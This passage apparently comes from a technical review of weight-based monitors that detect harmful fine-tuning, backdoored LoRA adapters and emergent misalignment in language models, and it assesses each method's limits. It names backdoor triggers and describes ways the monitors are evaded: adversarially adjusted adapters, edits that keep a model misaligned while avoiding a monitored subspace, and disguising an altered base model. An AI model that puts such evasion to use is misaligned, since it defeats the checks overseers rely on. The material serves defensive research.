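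This test also shows why low shares of harmful examples matter. At a share of 1%, a fine-tune has 100 harmful examples out of 10,000. On Llama, attacks succeeded 38 percentage points more often when the model had learned to comply with those requests than when it had learned to refuse them, and s_H was 0.26 higher. On Qwen, the differences were 12 points and 0.06. The compliant fine-tune had the higher score in all six pairs at 1% and all six at 5%, with three pairs per model at each share. A single harmful example in a fine-tune of 100 may change the weights too little to detect, but 100 in 10,000 are easier to detect and already do real damage.

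It is less certain whether TRACE can catch a bad run before it finishes. Bao and colleagues measured the score and the attack success rate at five points in each of six runs with 5% harmful data. Both generally rose during training, but the typical rank correlation between them within a run was only about 0.4, and in two runs it was zero or negative.

The background data was cleaner than the data a monitor would handle in practice. Before mixing in the harmful examples, Bao and colleagues removed every Tülu source devoted to safety, jailbreaks, refusals or open-ended chat. Harmless fine-tuning on these sources is the most likely to resemble harmful fine-tuning, so a realistic test would include them.

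### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the trouble with one direction

TRACE can use LoRA references to check a model trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights directly, and the reverse. Bao and colleagues built a separate set of references for each method and tried all the combinations. Each set gives a harmful direction, which points from the harmless references to the harmful ones. The last column gives the cosine between the two directions.

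| Rank correlation with harmful share | LoRA references, LoRA tested | Full references, full tested | LoRA references, full tested | Full references, LoRA tested | Cosine of harmful directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.991 | 0.940 | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.006 |
| Mistral | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.916 | 0.963 | 0.003 |
| OLMo | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.951 |

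On three of the four models, the two directions are nearly perpendicular. LoRA's random A matrix explains some of this. The earlier argument about random seeds implies that a LoRA delta and a full delta from the same gradient would have a cosine of about √(r/d_in), or 0.04 for a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs. The measured cosines are about a tenth of that, so the methods must differ in other ways too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes one such difference. At the usual low ranks, LoRA gives a weight matrix strong new directions unlike any of its original singular vectors, while full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the existing ones.

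OLMo's cosine of 0.951 is unusually high. In the studies described earlier, even two LoRA runs on the same data had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.42 when their seeds differed. Bao and colleagues don't explain the figure, and someone should check it before relying on it.

The ordering can survive even though the directions have so little in common, partly because a cosine of 0.006, though small, is about 200 times the chance level for Llama's query and value matrices. The score s_H also depends on a ratio, so it can stay the same when both cosines shrink. For example, if the two prototypes are perpendicular and equally long, a LoRA fine-tune with cosines of 0.2 with the harmful prototype and 0.6 with the harmless one scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A full fine-tune with cosines of 0.002 and 0.006 gets the same score.

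A check that flagged any fine-tune with a cosine above, say, 0.05 would miss every full fine-tune in this example, however harmful. So a single fixed direction can help rank fine-tunes made by another method, but a threshold set for one method doesn't work for another.

Even the ranking could fail on fine-tunes from outside this test. The fine-tunes tested here came from matched data and differed mainly in their harmful share, so a weak signal was enough to order them. Fine-tunes made by strangers would differ in many other ways. Altaf's harmless runs on instructions and on Wikipedia had cosines of 0.004 to 0.006 with each other, as large as the signal here. It would be safer to build references with both methods and use the set that matches the fine-tune being checked.

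Another problem with a single direction is that harmless data can move a model along it. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a danger direction by fine-tuning on unsafe answers and a safety direction by DPO, the preference training described earlier. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The projection onto the danger direction rose steadily, the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero, and a safety score based on the model's answers fell from about 5 to below 1. Two other models and a second dataset gave similar results.

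Here movement along the danger direction was a correct warning sign about behaviour, although nobody had trained the model to comply with harmful requests. A team has to decide whether to detect harmful training or weakened refusals, because either can occur without the other. The projection was a poor measure of the amount of damage. The first 6 units of movement lowered the safety score by about one point, and most of the collapse came later, when the weights were moving more slowly.

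Part of the rise may come from the training method rather than from danger. Wang and colleagues made the danger direction with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction with DPO. The harmless runs also used supervised fine-tuning, so any change common to that method would show up as movement towards danger. TRACE avoids this mismatch because all three of its banks were made with supervised fine-tuning.

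Wang and colleagues also found some benefit from using two directions. They scored individual training examples by how far each would move the model towards danger, sorted the examples into five groups by risk, and trained a model on each group. When the score used only the danger direction, attacks on the five models succeeded 68%, 21%, 6%, 16% and 4% of the time, from the highest-risk group to the lowest. When they subtracted movement towards safety from the score, the rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, falling with each step down in risk. This is only one comparison on one starting model, and the danger direction alone misplaced only one group, but the result agrees with Bao and colleagues' finding that harmless references make the score more reliable.

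### Backdoors, reinforcement learning and larger models

TRACE failed to detect backdoored models. Bao and colleagues used a public dataset that trains a model to give toxic answers whenever a prompt contains the trigger word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When half of the examples were poisoned, the models gave toxic answers at least 99.7% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.5% of the time without it. TRACE's AUROC over a range of poisoning rates was 0.232, so it usually gave backdoored fine-tunes lower risk scores than clean ones.

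At poisoning rates of 25% and 50%, the AUROC was 0.000. The fit can describe a delta only as a mixture of harmful compliance and harmless training, and a backdoor is neither. Perhaps a backdoored model's normal behaviour without the trigger looks like harmless training. Reversing the sign of the score would not help, because the score would then fail to detect harmful compliance.

Adding a fourth prototype, the average of 24 backdoored fine-tunes, raised the AUROC to 0.721. Results ranged from 0.990 on Qwen to 0.563 on OLMo, and each figure is based on 24 backdoored fine-tunes and at most five clean ones. With eight backdoor references instead of 24, the average AUROC was still only about 0.35. The references also used the same dataset and trigger as the fine-tunes being tested. A defender facing an unknown attacker could not arrange this match. Adding the prototype also lowered the AUROC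 for harmful compliance on familiar data from 0.911 to 0.875.

All of these fine-tunes used supervised learning, in which the model imitates example answers. Bao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or training in several stages, both of which are routine for commercial models. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters. TRACE perfectly separated fine-tunes with 5% harmful data from benign ones on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but each condition had only three runs.

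## Does the check survive a change of training method?

A weight check often fails when the training method changes. It can sort fine-tunes perfectly when they were all made the same way, then get every case wrong on fine-tunes made another way. TRACE kept its ranking when Bao and colleagues switched between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but every model in that test had learned by imitating example answers. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tests a bigger change by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with preference training and with adapters made without any training.

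Paul set the hypotheses and success criteria before training 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each adapter has rank 8 and changes the query and value matrices in every layer. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two answers.

| Adapters | How Paul made them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 10 |
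| Inverted harmlessness | DPO towards the more harmful answer | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO towards the less helpful answer | 6 |
| Injected refusal direction | Activation direction written into the weights | 6 |
| Injected sycophancy direction | Activation direction written into the weights | 4 |
| Left over from a pilot | DPO | 4 |

To make the injected adapters, Paul measured how activations differ between contrasting prompts and wrote that difference directly into the A and B matrices at a chosen strength. Paul labels every adapter outside the healthy group "drifted".

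### Preference training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β was 0.1 in Paul's runs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that comparing with the starting model also discourages the new model from moving too far from it.

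π equals π₀ at the start of training, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. Paul inverted the preferences by swapping the two answers.

Doubling the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer would leave the DPO loss unchanged. One DPO run therefore does roughly what a contrastive weight vector does by subtracting the weight changes of two runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers also teaches the model what they share with the rejected ones, so its weight changes should look different from DPO's even when both methods teach the same behaviour.

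### Size, shape and direction

Paul's check applies singular value decomposition to each of the 56 changed matrices and computes three kinds of features. It doesn't take the cosine of the whole delta with a behaviour direction.

Size features include the length of the delta and its largest singular value, σ₁. Shape features measure how evenly the change is spread over different directions. One is the stable rank, |ΔW|²/σ₁². Another is the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum. Three changes of the same size can have quite different shapes:

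| Singular values | Length | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 and 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.16 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| 2.24 and 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Direction features are cosines between the adapter's main output directions and those of the average healthy adapter. A logistic regression combines all the features into a drift score by turning their weighted sum into a probability.

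Size did not help identify what an adapter had learned. In a preliminary test on six DPO adapters, the size features had an AUROC of 0.275 for telling inverted harmlessness from inverted helpfulness, while the shape features had 1.00. The two objectives had changed the weights by the same amount after the same number of steps. In the main experiment, the direction features were weighted about ten times as heavily as the shape features and thirty times as heavily as the size features.

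An adapter's overall size also isn't a reliable general warning sign. In an earlier pilot, DPO adapters trained for 600 steps had overall sizes and shapes within 4% of the healthy average, although their behaviour had changed more than any other adapter's. The classifier still identified them from the pattern across layers.

### What the perfect scores are worth

The classifier separated healthy from drifted adapters with an AUROC of 1.00, and did the same for all six pairings of healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and injected-refusal adapters. The tests were very small, with 11 adapters in the healthy-drifted comparison and five in the comparison between the two DPO objectives. If three of those five had one objective and two had the other, a random ordering would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

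Paul also suggests that the query matrices can be used to detect a change and the value matrices to identify it. On the same five adapters, the AUROC was 0.50 for the query matrices alone, 0.83 for the value matrices alone and 1.00 for both together. But comparing three adapters with two gives only six pairs, so 0.83 and 1.00 differ by one pair.

The DPO adapters aren't independent of one another either. They share a seed and most of their settings, and differ mainly in their objective and number of training steps, which ranges from 50 to 2,000. An adapter trained for 300 steps may be almost the same as a checkpoint from halfway through a 600-step run. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier only had to recognise the same run at a different length.

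A more serious problem is that the healthy adapters all came from ordinary fine-tuning, while the drifted ones produced by training all came from DPO. The classifier could score perfectly by detecting DPO, regardless of what the model learned. Paul doesn't list this among the study's limitations. The study has no control set of adapters trained by DPO with the preferences the right way round.

The classifier might well misclassify that control. With the same seed, swapping the two answers exactly reverses the sign of the delta after the first step. Paul's features, like Altaf's overlap measure, may be the same for both deltas, because the singular values don't change and the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary. Later steps would break the symmetry, but the classifier could still misclassify safety training as its opposite.

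Paul's better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The analysis uses the whole deltas, including their signs, and doesn't need labels. Among 18 DPO adapters, the main component accounted for 20.6% of the variation and separated the two objectives perfectly. It had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06), although Paul had expected the length of training to dominate.

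However, the two objectives differ in their prompts as well as their preferences, so this component might partly reflect subject matter. Altaf's control kept the text the same and randomised the preferences, so it is better evidence that weights encode the preference itself.

### The injected adapters

Paul then trained the classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the injected ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.00. Paul's explanation is that every injected adapter got a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, and Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO would pass the injected adapters as safe. Whether it would depends on how the injected adapters scored against healthy ones, which Paul doesn't report separately.

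A linear classifier can easily fail like this. Suppose healthy adapters had an effective rank of about 4 and DPO adapters about 5. The classifier would learn to treat a higher rank as a sign of drift. An injected adapter has an effective rank close to 1, so the classifier would rate it healthier than any healthy adapter, although it resembles neither group. A check that measures distance from the healthy adapters in any direction would flag it. Paul suggests using this check as a fallback, alongside a separate classifier for each known training method.

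The injected adapters were also broken, and the model produced repetitive nonsense at every strength Paul tried. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 99.4% of the output as unsafe, while GPT-4o flagged none of 300 responses as harmful. So the result shows that the drift score can't be trusted on an unfamiliar kind of weight change, but not that a working adapter made by another method would also get a reversed score.

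A test on working models gave better results. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, looked for abliteration, the removal of a model's refusals, in published models. Combining a measure of the weight change with a measure of refusal in the activations separated 57 abliterated models from 37 harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 for the two measures separately. On model families not used to set the threshold, the check missed 4 of the 57 abliterated models and had a false positive rate of 11%. The check needs the true base model. If an attacker passes off the altered model as its own base, the measured weight change is zero and the check finds nothing.

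The check may still work after smaller changes of training method. Sun and colleagues trained a backdoor classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters. It failed on AdaLoRA but had an AUROC of 1.000 on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, which are closer to ordinary LoRA.

### Drift scores and harmful behaviour

To see whether drift scores predict harm, Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests and had Llama Guard judge the replies. Models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of the requests on average, compared with 26.6% for inverted harmlessness and 15.3% for inverted helpfulness. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters outside the pilot, the drift score and the compliance rate had a rank correlation of 0.72.

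That correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the score was close to a yes-or-no label, with healthy adapters at about 0.001 and DPO adapters at about 0.999. With 10 healthy adapters and 14 drifted ones, such a label could reach a correlation of 0.85 if every drifted adapter were more harmful than every healthy one. The actual correlation is lower partly because the six inverted-helpfulness adapters got high drift scores but were only slightly more compliant. A team using the score to find harmful models would treat those six as false alarms, though they may well be less helpful, which the test didn't measure.

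The length of the weight change becomes useful once the training objective is known. Among the inverted-harmlessness adapters, it had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Both grew with the number of training steps, so the correlation may hold only for runs that differ mainly in step count.

### Classifiers for backdoors

A team that doesn't have a direction for the behaviour it is worried about can train a classifier on labelled examples instead. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for backdoored adapters. They computed five statistics, such as the largest singular value's share of the total, for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers sorted 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters without error on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

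They trained a separate detector for each of these models, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, so the result doesn't show that one detector works across model families. The most informative statistic differed between models, and so could whether a high or low value indicated a backdoor. The training and test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Even on familiar triggers, zero false positives among 50 clean adapters is consistent with a true false-positive rate of nearly 6%.

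Unfamiliar backdoors are harder to detect. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on one type of attack and tested it on another, accuracy was only 50% to 64% (chance is 50%) in 11 of 12 combinations. Combining classifiers trained on three types raised accuracy on the fourth to 90% to 95%. They also tested an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier and adjusts an adapter to fool it. In one setting, 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection. Their backdoors still worked 79% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

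A weight statistic that works on one model can fail on a larger model from the same family. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much the size of the weight change varies across an adapter's matrices. This statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters with an AUROC of 1.000 on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.645 on the 7-billion-parameter version. Poisoning moved the statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of it on the larger one, where the random seed mattered more. The study had only four clean adapters for each model.

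The threshold didn't carry over between LoRA ranks either. Lelle's rank-16 threshold caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This problem is easier to fix, because an adapter's files include its rank.

### Watching the main directions of the change

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan use no labelled examples. They assume that the top singular vectors of a weight change correspond to whatever the fine-tuning mainly taught, good or bad. They take the top 20 output directions from two matrices in each layer. As the model runs, they record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction, and flag any input that produces a cosine outside the range seen so far.

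The false positive rate falls as the method processes more ordinary inputs. Among n inputs of the same kind, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a record high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 256,000 inputs. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were all below 1%.

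The method was more reliable than the classifiers when the training technique changed. It flagged 100% of triggered conversations on four of five backdoored LoRA models, 93% to 100% on fully fine-tuned models, and 99.8% on models with a backdoor planted through reinforcement learning. It flagged only 67% on the fifth LoRA model. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary inputs and had widened the normal range.

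But these figures are for spotting a trigger when someone uses it. The method can't show before release that an adapter has no backdoor, because a backdoor produces no unusual activation until its trigger appears. Its findings also need interpretation. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the inputs at the extremes of each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models, and Qwen did use emoji most. For OLMo 7B, none of the descriptions mentioned political content, although it made up 2% to 4% of the training data.

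### A language model as the reader

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had GPT-6 Astra judge fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M from a one-page summary of each one's weight changes. When a prompt contained the trigger, the main backdoor made the model write code that sent requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the intended one ending in ".test".

A script produces the page without running any text through the model. One table lists the words that align best with the main output directions of the weight change. The other uses only the last layer's feed-forward block to show which words the new weights make more likely where the model is about to write a given word from a sample answer. On one backdoored model's page, this table showed that the fine-tune made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean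 fine-tunes did.

The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the change correctly in all 40 cases. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, and 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. The reader also received a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do. When that description allowed the redirect, the reader flagged only one model. A cosine with a fixed direction can't distinguish an allowed redirect from an attack, because the same weight change may be an attack on one team and a paid service for another.

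The method flagged none of the 48 LoRA adapters with the same backdoor. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table about the last feed-forward block was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" on only 7 of the 48 pages. The backdoors were there, because the same reader caught 41 of the 48 from a page comparing the two models' outputs on six sample tasks. The summary was at fault, and a summary that covered attention matrices better might succeed.

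Even on fully fine-tuned models, comparing outputs caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models. A simple script reading the weight page caught 40, as many as the language model did, but it raised 26 false alarms among the clean models, while the language model raised 7. Other backdoors were harder to find. The language model caught 6 of the 15 models that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed one character of an address.

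### What each check must know in advance

| Check | What the team needs first | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a contrastive vector | A named behaviour, two opposing fine-tunes and harmless ones for comparison | Whether the weights moved towards that behaviour |
| Paul's classifier | Labelled healthy and drifted adapters made by the same method | Which known group the adapter resembles |
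| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier | 500 labelled adapters for each base model | Whether it resembles known backdoored adapters |
| *Watch the Weights* | The base model and plenty of ordinary inputs | Which inputs set off something unusual |
| Bulut's reader | The base model, 52 clean fine-tunes, sample tasks and a description of the intended change | A suspected change, in words |

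The checks that need no examples of bad behaviour appeal to teams that don't know what to look for, but their best results are on backdoors, where a specific trigger produces a specific output. Sycophancy has no trigger and no characteristic word like "invalid". Bulut describes an experiment by other researchers in which a leading language model had four attempts to pick the sycophantic one of two Gemma fine-tunes from their weights alone, and failed every time. To check for a behaviour that diffuse, a team probably still needs reference fine-tunes that show it, made by the same method as the model it wants to check.

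## Can weight changes warn of emergent misalignment before any evaluation?

Weight changes might be an early sign of emergent misalignment, before any evaluation is run, but the direct evidence comes from small models. In the most detailed later study, a related measure could not distinguish harmful from harmless training.

Fierro and Roger proposed comparing a new fine-tune's weight change with a direction for misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), they found that the cosine similarity between the two can detect emergent misalignment during training without any behavioural tests, but the evidence covers only models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper's description of this result includes no error rates.

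The idea depends on different kinds of bad data having something in common. Write the weight change from a bad dataset as

Δ = s + m + d

where s is what almost any fine-tune changes, m is a misalignment part that bad datasets share, and d is specific to the dataset, such as medical vocabulary. Let v be an "evil" contrastive vector like the ones Perin and colleagues built. If m points roughly along v, fine-tunes on bad medical advice and on insecure code should both have a higher cosine with v than harmless fine-tunes do. The check fails if bad datasets have no common m. It also fails if s overlaps with v, because harmless fine-tunes then score high too.

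According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arturi and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* that harmful fine-tuning tasks converge on a shared subspace of the weights in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is a reason to expect the weight changes from different harmful tasks to have a common part. Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in models of that size, but bad advice misaligns small models easily. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and got misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of questions outside those subjects.

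### A gradient that raises misalignment

Nadaf tested a related measure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The study uses 195 pairs of answers to 75 questions. Each pair has a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length. Misaligned models wrote both, so the pair should differ in content more than in style. The misalignment margin is the average over all pairs of

log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

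where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Before fine-tuning the margin is about −79, so the model strongly prefers the aligned answers. The gradient of the margin, the direction in which it rises fastest, is a behaviour direction that nobody has to fine-tune a model to get.

Nadaf computed the cosine between this gradient and two kinds of weight change. One is the first step of fine-tuning on a dataset, in which Adam moves every weight up or down by about the same amount. The other is the complete weight change of a published model that is already broadly misaligned.

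| Weight change | Average cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, requested for teaching | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |
| Finished model, bad medical advice | 0.0028 |
| Finished model, risky financial advice | 0.0037 |
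| Finished model, extreme sports | 0.0033 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Giving each question equal weight, rather than each pair, changes the figures for insecure code and harmless chat slightly, to 0.0192 and 0.0233.

Every real weight change scores far above chance, but a monitor can't use the ranking of scores to detect misalignment, because harmless chat scores higher than insecure code. A threshold low enough to catch the three misaligned models would also flag the first training step on secure code, harmless chat and everything else Nadaf tried.

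The first training step on the insecure code had a higher cosine than the first step on its matched educational version for 69% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be chance. However, the average difference was only 0.0014, about 7% of the cosine level common to both datasets. When monitoring one unknown fine-tune, there is no matched dataset whose cosine can be subtracted. The difference also did not predict behaviour, since the finished educational models gave at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure ones.

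Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found what looks like a much starker contrast between the same two datasets. In one weight matrix of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the gradients from insecure and educational examples were often perpendicular or even opposed. But Giordani first subtracted the mean gradient, which can produce opposition by itself. For example, the gradients (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88, but subtracting their mean, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Giordani's finding is therefore compatible with Nadaf's, in which the two datasets differed only slightly.

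The margin itself may be part of the problem. Nadaf trained one model on harmful data from four domains and another on a matching harmless mixture. The log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by 128 after the harmful training and by 115 after the harmless training, yet the model trained on harmful data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the other only 1.0%. Most of the increase evidently has a cause other than misalignment, and Nadaf did not identify that cause.

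### How a gradient differs from a contrastive vector

Nadaf's result bears on Fierro and Roger's proposal because the two directions are related. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, a contrastive vector built from one step of plain gradient descent on those misaligned and aligned answers would point along the gradient of the margin. Training on harmless chat still moves the weights in that direction, so contrasting two sets of answers does not guarantee a direction along which harmless training won't move the weights.

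A real contrastive vector comes from many training steps, though, and the gradient only describes how the margin changes near the starting weights. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, and its margin is 0.1x + y³. The gradient at the start is (0.1, 0), because y³ is flat there. If a misaligned fine-tune ends at (0, 2) and the opposite fine-tune ends at (0, −2), the contrastive vector is (0, 4).

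| New fine-tune | Rise in margin | Cosine with gradient | Cosine with contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5) | 3.4 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

A monitor based on the gradient would pass the dangerous fine-tune and flag the nearly harmless one, while the contrastive vector gets both right.

There is some theory for why real training might behave like this. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

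−tg + (t²/2)Hg

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose g is perpendicular to the few directions that matter for safety, but Hg is not. Movement in those directions then grows as t², and the damage, which grows with the square of the movement, as t⁴. At half the training time, only a sixteenth of the damage has happened, and a reading at the first step finds nothing. The result applies early in training, and Springer and colleagues could not measure the Hg term in a real model because it takes too much computation.

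LoRA is another reason for caution about the low cosines of the finished models. The first steps in Nadaf's table change every weight freely, whereas the three finished models are LoRA adapters. By the earlier argument, a LoRA delta and a full delta from the same gradient would have a cosine of about √(r/d_in), or 0.08 for a rank of 32 and 5,120 inputs. That alone would reduce a cosine of 0.0194 to about 0.0015. The finished models may therefore have moved at least as much towards misalignment as the first step on insecure code did. Monitoring requires comparing finished misaligned models with finished harmless ones made the same way, but Nadaf gives no cosines for the harmless ones.

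### Do misaligned models share a direction?

There is good evidence that emergently misaligned models' activations shift in similar directions, at least when the training data is bad advice. Nadaf measured how the three published models' activations differ from the original model's. On an index where 1 means identical directions, the shifts scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same kind. Random adapters are a weak baseline, however, because harmless fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice might also shift activations in similar directions.

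Nadaf's causal experiments provide stronger evidence. To find what the models might share, Nadaf had the original model read the same text twice, once after being told its writer was reckless and once after being told its writer was careful. The differences in activations define a "persona subspace" of at most four dimensions at each of three layers. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace's main direction to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without fine-tuning. Removing that subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

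Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components instead. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in a text, by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three of their fine-tunes, which would almost never happen if the rankings were unrelated. They then gave each model's top five heads the outputs they have in the original model:

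| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the effect is large for finance and sports. The three fine-tunes may not have changed the weights of those heads in the same way, because a head's output also changes when its inputs from earlier layers change.

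Models trained on bad advice may not share a misalignment direction with models trained on insecure code. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that misalignment directions in the activations of models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that a medical model gave fewer misaligned answers when its own direction was removed, and more when an insecure-code model's direction was removed. Changing the training data from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse, also lowered misalignment significantly. A vector built from evil conversations might therefore miss training on insecure code, the case that made emergent misalignment famous, even if it detects training on bad medical advice.

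Nadaf's best evidence from weights is an eight-dimensional subspace built from the three published models' updates to the matrices that write into the residual stream. When Nadaf ran a new fine-tune on narrow bad data, 17.1% of its update (measured by squared size) fell inside that subspace, against 0.16% expected by chance. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, but Nadaf built no equivalent subspace from harmless fine-tunes, and adapters trained on unrelated Wikipedia articles also overlap far more than expected by chance. A subspace also doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so an update from training against misalignment could fall inside it too.

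A further experiment shows that a model can become misaligned without using this subspace. Nadaf repeated the fine-tune while blocking changes inside the subspace, which cut its share of the update from 17.1% to 0.08%. The model still gave misaligned answers 20.9% of the time, compared with 22.6% without the block. A monitor that checked only those eight dimensions would have missed the misalignment. Nadaf ran each version only once, and ordinary training has no such block, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate evasion than about how often a monitor would miss an ordinary fine-tune.

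### Failed weight edits

Nadaf tested whether the persona subspace carried the misalignment. In each of the three published models, Nadaf deleted the part of the update that writes into that subspace, but this did not make the models safe again. Where the deletion changed anything, it weakened the behaviour the model had been trained on more than the broad misalignment.

The deleted part was only 0.3% of the update. A random subspace of the same size, 12 of 5,120 dimensions, would hold about 0.23%. Since the edit removed little more than a random deletion would have, it's no surprise that the misalignment survived.

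Two other edits also failed. In one, Nadaf stopped part of the original model from writing into the persona subspace and then injected the misalignment direction into its activations. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf measured the direction again in the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

All three edits turn an activation direction into a weight change in the same simple way, so they count as one failure rather than three. Nadaf also removed the same subspace from the weight updates during training, which made almost no difference (26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%). These results are a strong reason not to use an activation direction as a reference for weights. They are much weaker evidence against using a contrastive vector, which comes from trained weights. Perin and colleagues' evil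 vector did suppress evil answers that system prompts had called for, though removing a trained disposition may be harder.

### A score based on curvature

Springer and colleagues built a different warning score from weights, without any misaligned fine-tune as a reference. They used 100 safe answers to estimate the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much a small change to the weights in each direction alters the probabilities the model gives. Their overlap score is

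ΔWᵀFΔW

with ΔW written as one long vector and compressed at random to 4,096 numbers. It is high when a fine-tune moves weights to which safe answers are sensitive.

The score was tested on seven datasets and two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Under full fine-tuning, it separated bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data from the harmless datasets. It missed one dataset, a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had chosen because fine-tuning on them damages safety. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

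Even in the successful half, the low-scoring group included maths data that made a model much more harmful. Full fine-tuning of Qwen on 100 maths problems raised its harmfulness rating from 1.24 to 3.42 out of 5, close to the 3.86 reached after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The score seems to have tracked how dangerous the datasets look better than how harmful the models became. The ratings come from harmful requests, so they measure harmful compliance rather than emergent misalignment. Like Altaf's overlap measure, the score also ignores the sign of ΔW.

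### When misalignment appears

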